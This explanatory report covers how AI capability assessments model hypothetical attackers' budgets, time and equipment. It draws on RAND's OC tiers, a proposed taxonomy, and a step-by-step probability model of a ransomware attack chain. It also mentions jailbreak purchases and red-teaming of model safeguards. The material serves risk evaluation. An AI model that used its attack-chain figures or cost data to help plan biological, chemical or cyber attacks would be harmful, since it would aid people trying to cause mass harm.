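# What attackers are assumed to afford: budget, time and equipment in AI capability assessments

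## What is an actor profile, and what does it do in a capability assessment?

An AI capability assessment is a set of tests meant to establish whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm. Companies that build the most advanced models run them before release and publish some of the results. Government AI security institutes and independent groups run their own. For deliberate misuse, assessors concentrate on biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

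An *actor profile* is the assessor's description of a hypothetical attacker who tries to misuse the model, covering their skill, people, money, time, equipment and access. The attacker's *baseline resources* are whatever they have or can buy before getting any help from the model. The profile matters because the same model can be useless to an attacker who needs a laboratory and cannot get one, superfluous to an attacker who employs people who know more than it does, and a large help to someone in between.

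An early paper on this problem, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024), reviewed two small studies from late 2023 and early 2024. In these studies, people playing malicious actors planned biological attacks, some with a leading language model and some with only a search engine. The model gave no statistically significant advantage. Those models are long out of date, so the result has little bearing on current ones, but two of the paper's other points remain more relevant. An attacker with a competent plan still needs sophisticated equipment, time, and tacit knowledge (skill that comes from practice rather than written instructions) to make a weapon. The few studies published by then had also tested for different risks, on different assumptions about which threats to guard against.

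### From a feared harm to a judgement

An assessment usually begins with the harm. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, the company's policy for its most capable models, starts from a set of catastrophic outcomes. For each outcome, Meta works out threat scenarios, or ways the harm could come about, and identifies the key capabilities that would make each scenario possible. The model is then tested for those capabilities.

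In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They assembled a set of typical attack chains, the sequences of steps from scouting a target to stealing or damaging something. They then looked for the *bottlenecks* in each chain, using records of past breaches and expert estimates of the relative cost of each phase. They call any stage that significantly hinders the attacker a bottleneck, whereas this report uses the word for the step that most limits an attacker's chance of success, given the baseline resources. For each bottleneck they propose a test that measures how far the model cuts the time, skill or effort involved, and they combine the results into a score for the whole model.

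The team concedes that putting numbers on these costs is subjective and depends on context. Much of that context is who the attacker is. Finding a previously unknown software flaw can take an expert months, and an intelligence service can pay for that work while a teenager can't.

The tests measure *uplift*, the change that access to the model makes to an attacker's chance of success, time or cost. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), one RAND paper defines uplift broadly, as any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI, whereas the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) ties uplift studies to bad actors and real-world harmful tasks. The broad definition covers any user, including a student who designs a better class experiment with AI, so only the narrower one requires the assessor to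 specify who the user is.

Most developers' safety policies contain *capability thresholds*, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research nonprofit METR, describes as levels of capability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. METR notes that developers compare test results with these thresholds to decide whether a model has crossed one. Some thresholds specify a type of actor. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a Meta model, considers two outcomes of this kind: medium-impact biological and chemical weapons spreading to actors of low and moderate skill, and high-impact biological weapons spreading to actors of high skill. Both outcomes specify the actors' skill but not their money or equipment.

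A threshold of this kind is a sentence in a policy, so a test score can't be compared with it directly. The assessor therefore needs a *difficulty bar*, the level of performance at which they become concerned, given the actor profile. Revising the profile can move the bar even if the threshold stays the same for years.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, give an invented example that runs the whole way from attacker to bar:

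- The attackers are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and modest resources (about $15,000), who want to make one of the most tightly controlled biological agents.
- The assessor assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such groups.
- It would therefore be worrying if a model gave doctorate-level advice on technique in a form that beginners could use.
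- The test is a set of multiple-choice questions on laboratory troubleshooting. A score under 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, counts as strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. A higher score is weak evidence that the model has it, and calls for more testing.

This example is clearer than most real reports, but it doesn't specify what the $15,000 buys. If the money can't cover a workspace and materials, the group's obstacle is resources rather than technique, and a high score on troubleshooting matters less than it seems to. If the money can hire someone experienced, the obstacle is different again.

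### Where resources enter

As a harmless example, suppose a beginner and a funded team each want to build a miniature steam locomotive big enough to pull its driver. The beginner has a garage, hand tools, a few hundred dollars and free weekends. The team has a machine shop, a machinist on staff, a budget for custom parts and a year. Both must read the drawings, get castings, machine the parts to a fine tolerance, assemble the boiler, set the valve timing, and find out why the engine doesn't run at first. An assessor wants to know whether an AI model makes either of them more likely to finish.

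The assessor has to decide which steps to assume the attacker can already do. The team can machine parts, so the assessor grants it that step. Testing the model on lathe work would waste effort and could mislead, because a model that explained lathes badly would lose marks for advice the team would never ask for. The assessor does not grant the beginner that step. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's capstone at Tsinghua University, recommends this approach for real assessments. The tester prepares the sub-steps the attacker could already do and supplies them as hints, so that the model does not fail where the attacker needed no help.

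The assessor can test for help with anything the profile does not already grant the actor. For the team, that leaves valve timing and fault-finding. For the beginner, the obvious gap is machining. A model that only produces text cannot supply a lathe, but it might help the beginner choose a design that can be made with hand tools or find a supplier of finished parts, and a good test would look for that kind of help. A precise score on a machining theory quiz would have no bearing on whether the beginner ends up with a running locomotive.

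The actor profile also affects what score a model needs for its help to matter. The team can try ten suggestions about the valves, recognise the seven bad ones and lose only an afternoon, so a model that is right three times in ten may be worth having, provided that its good suggestions go beyond what the machinist knows. The beginner has money for one set of castings and cannot tell good advice from bad, so the advice can be elementary but has to be right nearly every time. Giving the actor more resources can therefore change what the assessment should measure as well as the passing score, which depends on how the chances of success at each step combine.

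Assumptions about what an attacker has are easy to overlook in a real test because they often take up only half a sentence. McCaslin and colleagues provide a sample test question, with sensitive parts redacted, that includes an instruction to assume access to a high-containment laboratory with standard equipment. They do not present it as a test for the $15,000 group, and it would be a poor one because a score on it measures what the model could do for someone who already has access to such a laboratory.

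### Owning, buying and waiting

An attacker's resources are of several kinds, and one kind can't always replace another. Zhang describes an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI systems, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Infrastructure is the physical and digital assets the attacker can already use. Money covers what the attacker could still buy, such as computing power, laboratory access or other people's services. Time horizon is how long the attacker keeps working towards the goal, including preparation. For the beginner, these last three are hand tools, a few hundred dollars and free weekends.

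One of Zhang's worked examples shows why a profile's entries should be kept separate. A radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology has been working alone for several months, with access to a shared university laboratory and less than $1,000 to spend. An assessor would dismiss this person if the profile recorded only money, and might rank them with a well-funded group if it recorded only equipment. Zhang concludes that such an attacker has little use for a model that fills gaps in knowledge. Help with planning and logistics would matter more, so the assessor should test for that and recruit people with real expertise to stand in for the attacker.

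Attackers can't freely convert one entry in the profile into another. Buying equipment requires a willing seller, and delivery takes time. Borrowed equipment is cheap, but the lender can take it back, which is why Zhang's scale for infrastructure separates access through an institution from facilities that the attacker owns and runs. The scale begins below both, with what any member of the public can get, and ends above them, with large permanent facilities. Zhang takes the distinction between borrowed and owned from the Diamond Model, an older scheme for analysing computer intrusions.

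Money and infrastructure are harder to separate in cyber cases. Zhang's other example is a criminal group of five that uses rented infrastructure, but Zhang places it in the tier for infrastructure that an attacker owns and controls. That looks wrong by the document's own definitions, since whoever rents out a server can also switch it off. Rented capacity arguably belongs under money. An assessor who counts the same servers under both headings would overstate the group's resources.

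An attacker with six months can fail, learn and try again, or wait for a better moment. A test session lasts hours or days, and people new to the test environment spend the first part of it finding their way around. Zhang warns that a session too short for the assumed time horizon will understate what the attacker could do, for reasons unrelated to the model.

### How tests build in an attacker

Assessors use three main kinds of test, and each contains assumptions about resources whether or not anyone wrote them down.

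Automated tests give the model questions or multi-step tasks with no human user involved. Assumptions about the attacker enter only through the set-up, which includes the software tools the model may call, the number of attempts it gets and the laboratory it is told to imagine. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tasks for AI systems that act over many steps, reports that models already match or exceed experts on certain tasks. To get from this measure of the model's ability to an estimate of danger, an assessment must also specify who would have the model's output and what they could do with it.

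In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get harmful help from the model, so the specialists themselves are part of the actor profile. Zhang notes that the results depend on who they are and what the organisers give them to work with. A virologist who pretends to be a novice still knows which answers are wrong.

An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who have only other sources, such as internet search. The choice of participants sets the skill level in the actor profile, and the tasks and time limit set much of the rest. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, in which novices with several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with internet search. The tasks did not test whether these novices could obtain or use equipment.

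All three also depend on *elicitation*, the work testers do to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. This work takes money and skill, so the amount testers do reflects a guess about the attacker. As the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires elicitation to be at least state of the art and to match the capabilities of potential misuse actors. These requirements are compatible when the assumed attacker is a state programme, but they conflict when it is a novice with a chatbot subscription, and the assessor then has to choose one or report both.

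### How often assessors state the profile

The abstract of RAND's *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* warns that the meaning of test results depends on design choices that are often implicit or poorly documented. Assumptions about the attacker are often among them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) aims to analyse what models can do, who might misuse them and under what conditions. Under "who", its biological analysis lists easier access to known agents, enhancement of existing agents and development of new ones. These are kinds of harm, and they don't specify an attacker's budget.

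In April 2026 Zhang went through the safety policies of twelve developers and copied out every description of an attacker. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia had none for either weapons or cyberattacks. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Zhang argues that results based on different, unstated assumptions about the attacker cannot be compared, because each measures a change from a different starting point.

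Zhang considers the fair objection that organisations worry about different threats, and a common scheme might force them into one view. Zhang replies that a shared vocabulary only makes the disagreement visible. That seems right, but the six-part scheme is still a proposal. Zhang checked it against a list of criteria for good taxonomies and worked through two examples, but this does not show that two assessors who start from the same profile would build similar tests. Among the twelve policies, the fullest description of an attacker came from Magic, a small developer whose 2024 policy specified the cyber attacker's level of education, time in months and computing budget.

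## How much money and time do published profiles give an attacker?

Only a few published profiles put figures on an attacker's money and time. The most complete set is in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, which sorts attacks into five tiers of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, and specifies the people, skill, time, budget and infrastructure for each. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a weaker attacker, a "novice" who works alone. Magic's 2024 policy, as Zhang quotes it, describes a student-level hacker with a large computing budget.

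| Profile | People and skill | Time | Money | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure; no access to the target |
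| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure; no access to the target. OC3 also covers insiders, who have far fewer resources and less expertise but significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other relevant professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
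| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades; state resources as in OC4 |
| Novice | One person with little or no relevant experience | More than two weeks per attempt | Under $30,000 | None stated |
| Magic's cyber attacker | One person at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate | Three months | $1 million in computing power | None stated |

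### What RAND's figures mean

RAND's budgets are ceilings, and each applies to a single operation. An attack belongs in OC2 if it is roughly equal to or weaker than what one capable professional could do in several weeks with $10,000. RAND developed the tiers in consultation with experts, and for the report as a whole it interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. RAND treats the tiers as thresholds on a continuum and their names as examples only, so an attacker who fits the name of one tier but the definition of another belongs in the tier whose definition fits.

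The budget ceilings rise unevenly from tier to tier, by factors of 10, 100, 10 and 100. A group with $20,000 and a group with $900,000 therefore both have OC3 budgets. Money also accounts for less of an attacker's strength at the higher tiers than it seems to. At their ceilings, OC3 and OC4 both have $100,000 per person, to cover several months at OC3 and a full year at OC4. If that sum had to cover salaries, which the definitions leave open, an OC4 operation would have little left for anything else. OC4 attackers are stronger because there are ten times as many of them and they have a state's infrastructure and legal protection. An assessor who copies only the $10 million into a profile leaves out most of what makes OC4 dangerous.

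RAND also warns that the cost of an attack is a poor guide to what established attackers can do. A state that has already developed its tools can reuse them, so its next operation costs far less than it would cost a newcomer. Similarly, the funded team in the locomotive example would spend less on a second engine because it already has a machine shop.

The OC5 ceiling is high even for a government. RAND cites a claim that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, or 10% to 20% of its military budget. A billion-dollar operation spread over four years would use $250 million a year, roughly a third to two thirds of that spending. This fits RAND's description of OC5 as the handful of operations that matter most to the most capable states. RAND estimates that each of these states can also carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

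### Tiers for thieves

RAND drew up the tiers for the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies them, with the same figures, to the theft of the techniques and know-how behind AI models. This is a small extension, because similar attackers would be breaking into the same companies. A bigger budget helps only against targets that a low-budget attack can't breach. But the experts consulted for the paper judged some ways in, such as exposed login credentials and misconfigured systems, to be feasible for every tier including OC1, mainly because of defenders' mistakes.

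Using a model to make a biological or chemical weapon is much further from what the profiles describe. The attackers in OC1 to OC3 are information security people, and none of RAND's five definitions mentions a laboratory, materials or training in biology. An assessor who wants an "OC2 biologist" has to rewrite the entries for skill and infrastructure, and then has no particular reason to believe that $10,000 and several weeks still represent a comparable threat.

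The budgets may also be far too low. RAND places well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, which has a ceiling of $1 million per operation. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, spent roughly $69 million in 2026 dollars on its sarin programme, by Zhang's figures. The comparison is loose because Aum's total covers a whole programme rather than one operation, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly seventy times.

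Google DeepMind seems to use RAND's tiers only for their original purpose, which is to rate potential thieves. In a passage of its 2025 policy that Zhang quotes, the company reasons that the attackers likely to gain most from help with weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the OC3 level. It describes these weapon-makers separately from RAND's scale and gives no figures for their resources.

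The tiers transfer better to cyberattacks because they describe the right kind of skills and infrastructure, but the target still differs. When RAND asked experts how feasible each attack method was for each tier, it told them to assume an average technology company with only basic, widely available security. An OC2 attacker who could steal from that company might fail against a well-defended power grid.

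### A novice with $30,000

Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could argue that an AI assistant is safe to release. The argument is a safety case, a structured set of claims and evidence that the risk stays below some level. In their hypothetical example, the assistant could help with a serious attack, and the developer relies on safeguards such as filters and account bans to keep that help from attackers. The attacker, whom they also call a "lone wolf", is an individual with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000.

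The two weeks in this profile are the minimum length of a misuse attempt, which can run for months. Clymer and colleagues count an effort as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it, and they assume that anyone who gives up sooner will fail.

The $30,000 matters less than its place in the definition suggests, because the risk estimate has no variable for money. The developer multiplies the expected number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from a successful one. The chance of success depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. Clymer and colleagues explicitly assume that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.

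Money does affect how the developer tests and maintains the safeguards. The people hired to break them should have at least the resources of a novice. The developer also buys *jailbreaks* (tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) on black markets if the price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend. Under this rule, a $5,000 jailbreak is a problem and a $100,000 one isn't. The $30,000 figure could decide such cases, but Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they give that figure in a table of definitions with no derivation beside it. Citing it as an estimate of what lone attackers have would be a mistake.

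No tier on RAND's scale describes a novice with $25,000, who has more money than OC2 allows but less skill than OC1 assumes. The scale is cumulative, so each tier includes the capacities of the tiers below it. RAND accepts that a single scale is a simplification and advises readers to pick the tier that fits best and adjust from there, but for this novice they would have to change most of the profile.

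### A student with $1 million

Magic's policy also gives its attacker a large budget relative to their skill. It describes someone at the level of a talented undergraduate, "spending 3 months and $1m in compute", with a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. On RAND's scale, a ten-person criminal syndicate has that budget, whereas Magic's attacker is one person who may be less skilled than RAND's lone professional.

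Few undergraduates have $1 million, so the profile makes more sense if the computing power is mainly for running the model. In that case, Magic is stating how much work by the model it would count when deciding whether the model is dangerous. The budget covers only computing, so an assessor shouldn't read it as $1 million in cash that the student could spend on an experienced accomplice or on access to the target. For biological and chemical weapons, the wording that Zhang extracted from the same policy mentions only a non-expert or an expert and gives no budget or time period.

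### Policies without figures

Of the attacker descriptions that Zhang copied from the twelve developers' policies, only Magic's includes a sum of money. Anthropic instead refers to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", Meta to "a group with extensive resources" and Microsoft to "a well-resourced and expert actor".

Skill gets more attention than money or time. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of a basic technical background, and Microsoft equates an expert with someone who has a doctorate in a related field. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, describes a person with only introductory biology experience. This may be because a developer can recruit biology undergraduates for a test but can't easily recruit people who have exactly $30,000 and a motive to cause harm.

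Published profiles rarely specify how much time an attacker has. Meta's policy mentions a month, but as a measure of the work, not of the attacker's time. Meta is concerned about a model that finds, for much less money or time, things that would take teams of human experts a month or more.

Readers can't consistently fill in the missing amounts from RAND's report. RAND uses "well-resourced" for terrorist organisations in OC3, where budgets go up to $1 million. Google DeepMind uses the same word for state actors, which could be anywhere up to OC5, where budgets go up to $1 billion. Two developers could therefore use the same wording for attackers whose budgets differ a thousandfold.

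Zhang's survey covers only safety policies, and a company might describe its attackers more fully in the reports it publishes with each model. The policies also change quickly. One edition of METR's overview lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Zhang read version 3.1. Zhang adds that DeepSeek, MiniMax and other major developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have largely published no descriptions of attackers. These developers can't withdraw a released model if they misjudged who would use it.

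### Zhang's scale

Zhang proposes to replace such labels with numbered tiers. Three of the six attributes in the scheme concern resources.

| Tier | Money | Time horizon | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal: under $1,000 | Impulsive: under 24 hours | General: publicly available resources |
| 2 | Low: $1,000 to $50,000 | Expedient: 24 hours to a week | Privileged: restricted or institutional access |
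| 3 | Moderate: $50,000 to $1 million | Deliberate: a week to a month | Dedicated: purpose-built and under the attacker's own control |
| 4 | High: $1 million to $10 million | Sustained: one to six months | Extensive: large-scale, sustained facilities |
| 5 | Substantial: over $10 million | Enduring: over six months | No fifth tier |

An attacker can be in a different row in each column, which is the main improvement on RAND's single ladder. The $30,000 novice, for example, is Low on money but Deliberate or higher on time. An assessor who is unsure can give a range of tiers. The scale is coarse at the top, where eight-month and eight-year plans are both Enduring, and $11 million and $1 billion programmes are in the same tier.

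Zhang divided infrastructure into tiers by reasoning about what stops an attacker. The time tiers draw on records of terrorist planning and of how long intruders stay in a network before anyone notices. For the money tiers, Zhang looked for natural clusters in what attackers have spent, then checked the tiers against current prices for computing, hacking tools and laboratory equipment.

Zhang's tier names may not match how other reports use similar words. In February 2026 Anthropic reported, in a passage Zhang quotes, that it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang's Moderate tier covers budgets of at most $1 million, which is surely less than Anthropic had in mind for a state weapons programme.

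### Forty cheap plots and a few expensive ones

The main evidence for the money tiers is Oftedal's *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (2015). The study used court documents and media reports to trace how 40 cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 raised, moved and spent money. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), which published the study, estimates in its summary that three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. Zhang finds that nearly all of them belong in the Low tier or below.

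The money mostly came from ordinary sources. Oftedal found that 90% of the cells generated some income and half financed themselves entirely, most commonly from members' salaries and savings. Only one in four received money from an international organisation such as al-Qaida, and that share fell over time.

Above $50,000, Zhang has to rely on individual cases. The September 11 attacks, at roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, are in the Moderate tier. This is consistent with Levitt's (2017) testimony to the US House of Representatives that the attacks cost about $500,000 at the time and took years of planning. The ransomware gang Conti is in the High tier, and Aum Shinrikyo's $69 million is in the Substantial tier. At the low end, the attacker who stabbed a British member of parliament in 2010 spent $75 at most.

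Three large cases are too few to determine the upper boundaries. If Zhang had drawn the line between Moderate and High at $4 million instead of $1 million, September 11 would still fall below it and Conti, which spent about $6 million according to the news report Zhang cites, would still fall above it. The $10 million line could move to $50 million without reclassifying any of the three. The totals are also hard to compare, because September 11's covers one operation, Aum's covers a weapons programme, and Conti's covers a year of salaries, tools and services. Zhang concedes that data at the top are sparse and calls the Substantial tier a preliminary attempt.

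Three of Zhang's four boundaries ($1,000, $1 million and $10 million) are also RAND ceilings. This match adds little support to either scale, because Zhang used RAND's definitions as one source and anyone might choose such round numbers.

### Spending and means

Zhang defines the money attribute as the capital available to an attacker, but the evidence is what attackers spent, which is only a lower bound on what they had. A cell that spent $8,000 may have had much more.

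Some evidence suggests that many plots were cheap by choice. ICCT (2017), a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, reports that Islamic State and other jihadist groups try to keep the cost of an attack low so that supporters can take part whether they are rich or poor. A movement with that strategy will carry out many cheap attacks even if its members can afford more, but poverty would produce a similar record, so spending totals alone can't show which explanation is right. ICCT also reports that petty crime helped pay for up to 40% of plots in Europe. The plotters may have had no other money, or they may already have been criminals who had been told that stealing was a legitimate way to fund the cause.

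The difference between what attackers spent and what they could have spent matters because a capable model might change what is worth buying. Suppose three people have $40,000 between them in savings and credit, but spend $5,000 on the only attack they know how to carry out. A researcher later records another cheap plot. If a model then made a $30,000 attack practical for similar groups, they could pay for it straight away. An assessor who had taken the recorded $5,000 as such a group's budget would have ruled that attack out as unaffordable.

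Oftedal's sample is also limited to jihadist cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe, whereas an assessor of biological or chemical misuse needs to know about people who would attempt that kind of weapon. Those people may be richer and more patient than the average plotter, or they may be isolated individuals with fewer resources. Among the incidents Zhang uses to anchor the tiers, only Aum's involved a chemical weapons programme, and it was by far the most expensive. Even so, Aum's total spending doesn't show how much the attack required, because a wealthy group can waste a lot of money.

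The records on small cells make it reasonable to assume that an ordinary plotter can find at least several thousand dollars without a sponsor, but they don't establish an upper limit. To set one, an assessor would need evidence of how much such people could raise, such as their wages, savings and access to credit. Oftedal found that most cells had an income, which suggests that they may have been able to raise a good deal more than they spent.

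## How does a resource assumption decide which task is the bottleneck and which score is worrying?

Extra attempts are one of the main things an attacker gains from money and time, just as the locomotive team, unlike the beginner, could pay for spare castings. A short calculation shows how much difference extra attempts make.

Suppose a project has several steps and fails if any one of them fails. Its chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps have worked. If each try at a step succeeds with probability p, then n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

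### One try or five

A project might have three steps, with success rates of 50%, 20% and 90% per try. An actor who gets one try at each step has a 9% chance of finishing (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9). An equally skilled actor who gets five tries at each step has about a 65% chance, because the chances of completing the steps rise to about 97%, 67% and almost 100%.

Now suppose that an AI model raises the middle step from 0.2 to 0.6 per try and has no effect on the rest.

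| | One try per step | Five tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without the AI model | 9% | 65% |
| Chance of success with it | 27% | 96% |
| Ratio of improvement | 3 | 1.5 |
| Gain in percentage points | 18 | 31 |

The AI model raises the poorer actor's chance of success more as a ratio, and the richer actor's more in percentage points. Both measures are valid, but the expected number of extra attacks depends on the percentage-point increase and on how many actors of each kind there are. If there are ten one-try actors for every five-try actor, and each attempts one project, the AI model would add 1.8 expected successes among the ten and 0.31 for the five-try actor.

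The middle step is the bottleneck for both actors before the AI model arrives, and the first step is the bottleneck afterwards. An even better model that made the middle step certain to succeed would raise the one-try actor's overall chance of success from 27% to 45%, but the five-try actor's only from 96% to 97%. An assessor worried about the five-try actor should therefore look closely at weak and middling performance, and can mostly ignore the difference between good and excellent.

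Resources can also change which step is the bottleneck. Suppose the middle step is computer work that costs almost nothing to repeat, while the other steps use up expensive materials. An actor with five tries at the middle step and one at each of the others has a 30% chance of success overall. The first step, at 50%, is now the bottleneck, because five tries raise the chance of passing the middle step to 67%. A test of the middle step would therefore measure help with the wrong task, even though that step is still the hardest to pass in a single try.

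An AI model can also help by making each try cheaper, which an assessor who measured only accuracy would miss. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that expensive stages have mostly limited complex cyberattacks to well-resourced actors, and that the main danger from AI is a collapse in those costs. In the three-step example, an AI model that halved the cost of every try, without making any try more likely to work, would give the one-try actor two tries per step. Their chance of success would rise from 9% to 27%, the same increase as if the AI model had tripled the chance of success at the middle step.

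Which steps count as bottlenecks depends on whether they are judged by the resources they take or by their likelihood of success. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the Google DeepMind team treats a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources, so a slow step that always works can qualify. Murray, Barrett and colleagues put more weight on likelihood of success, which they think applies more widely across types of risk. The retry formula needs both, since the likelihood of success sets p and the resources required help to set n.

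### From a ceiling to a difficulty bar

An assessor can run the calculation backwards by setting the highest chance of success they would tolerate and working out the success rate this allows at the middle step. If total success must stay below 10%, the middle step may reach about 22% per try for the one-try actor, but only about 2% for the five-try actor. The difficulty bar moves even though the tolerated risk and the odds at the other steps are the same in both cases.

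The 2% figure needs care because the five-try actor in the example already has a 65% chance of success without AI. A 10% ceiling is useful for that actor only if the middle step is nearly impossible without AI. An assessor starting from the original odds might prefer to limit how much the AI model adds to them, and the choice of limit can reverse which actor gets the stricter bar.

| Rule | Bar at the middle step, one try | Bar at the middle step, five tries |
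|---|---|---|
| Total success stays below 10% | 22% | 2% |
| The AI model adds less than 10 percentage points | 42% | 26% |
| The AI model less than doubles total success | 40% | No bar |

The doubling rule can't flag any AI model for the five-try actor, even one that guarantees success, because a 65% chance can't double. This seems like a serious flaw in a rule for well-resourced attackers, and a reason to report the starting chance alongside any claim that an AI model "doubles" or "triples" someone's odds.

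Other industries use absolute ceilings. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. AI assessments more often focus on the risk a model adds, which Zhang calls marginal risk.

Each of these bars is a chance of success at a step, not a test score. An AI model that answers 22% of troubleshooting questions correctly doesn't give its user a 22% chance of completing the step, so the assessor still needs a way to convert test scores into chances of success.

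### When retrying doesn't help

If a step requires equipment that the actor can't get, both the step and the whole project have zero chance of success, however many times the actor tries and however well an AI model scores on the other steps.

This relies heavily on one entry in the profile, and "can't get" often means "would probably fail to get". If the actor has a 5% chance of borrowing the equipment each time they try, five independent tries give them a 23% chance of getting it, so the other steps matter again.

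The obstacle need not be physical. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked cybersecurity experts what limits the number of ransomware gangs (groups that lock a victim's files and demand payment). Some said the hardest part is getting an established operation to accept you as an affiliate. LockBit, one such operation, asked for a one-bitcoin deposit. Better code wouldn't remove that obstacle. Others thought newcomers could instead use old, freely available ransomware. Some doubted this, because victims take a threat more seriously if they recognise the name behind it.

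Retrying also helps less than the formula predicts when the tries aren't independent. A machinist who has misread the drawing will ruin the fifth casting in the same way as the first. In the three-step example, the 0.2 at the middle step could mean either that every actor has a one-in-five chance on every try, or that one actor in five has the skill to succeed every time and the rest always fail. If each actor tried only once, the results would look the same in both cases. With five tries, the overall chance of success is 65% in the first case and only 19% in the second.

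If skill decides everything, the difficulty bar also moves, and the 10% ceiling allows the five-try actor to reach about 10% at the middle step instead of 2%. Most real steps are probably somewhere in between, with some failures due to bad luck and others to a gap the actor doesn't know about. To find out where a step falls, a tester would have to let the same participants retry after they fail and record how many ever succeed.

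The experts consulted by Murray and colleagues pointed out that trial and error inside a victim's network could alert the victim. Suppose each failed try at the middle step has a one-in-four chance of being noticed and ending the project. The chance of getting through that step in five tries then falls from 67% to 46%, and even unlimited tries would not raise it above 50%. Learning makes later tries more likely to work than the first, because an intruder who has found one way to move between machines can often reuse it.

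### A ransomware gang, step by step

Murray and colleagues apply the same logic to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. Each scenario combines an attacker from RAND's OC tiers with a type of target and a method of attack. They calculate its expected annual damage by multiplying the number of actors, the attempts each actor makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.

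Their most detailed example is a gang of about ten people, with around $1 million, that attacks small businesses. The gang breaks in, copies sensitive files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The figures below assume the gang gets no useful help from AI. Murray and colleagues drew them from industry reports, case studies and their own judgement, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed them.

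| Step | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in through a public web application | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining higher access rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gathering sensitive files | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copying the files out | 85% | 70–90% |
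| Encrypting data and blocking recovery | 80% | 60–90% |
| Getting the victim to pay | 30% | 15–50% |

The success probabilities of the nine technical steps multiply to 6.4%. Scouting and obtaining tools count as certain, because an attempt starts only once the gang has done both.

The bottleneck depends on what the gang wants. If it wants to cause damage, the step least likely to succeed is running malicious code, which has a 50% chance. If it wants money, the bottleneck is getting the victim to pay, which reduces the chance that an attempt earns a ransom to about 1.9%. The experts disagreed about whether AI would help get victims to pay. Some thought it could make the gang more persuasive or find more damaging files to threaten victims with. Others replied that payment depends on company policy, and that police negotiators would be far better than an AI model.

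No single technical step limits the gang very much. Perfect help with running code would only double its overall chance of success, to 12.8%, but an AI model that halved the chance of failure at all nine steps would raise it to 29%. Help across many steps may also be more realistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes from extensive research that AI systems can now support attackers at several steps of the chain. An assessment that tests only the worst bottleneck could therefore find a modest effect and miss the larger one from help across the chain.

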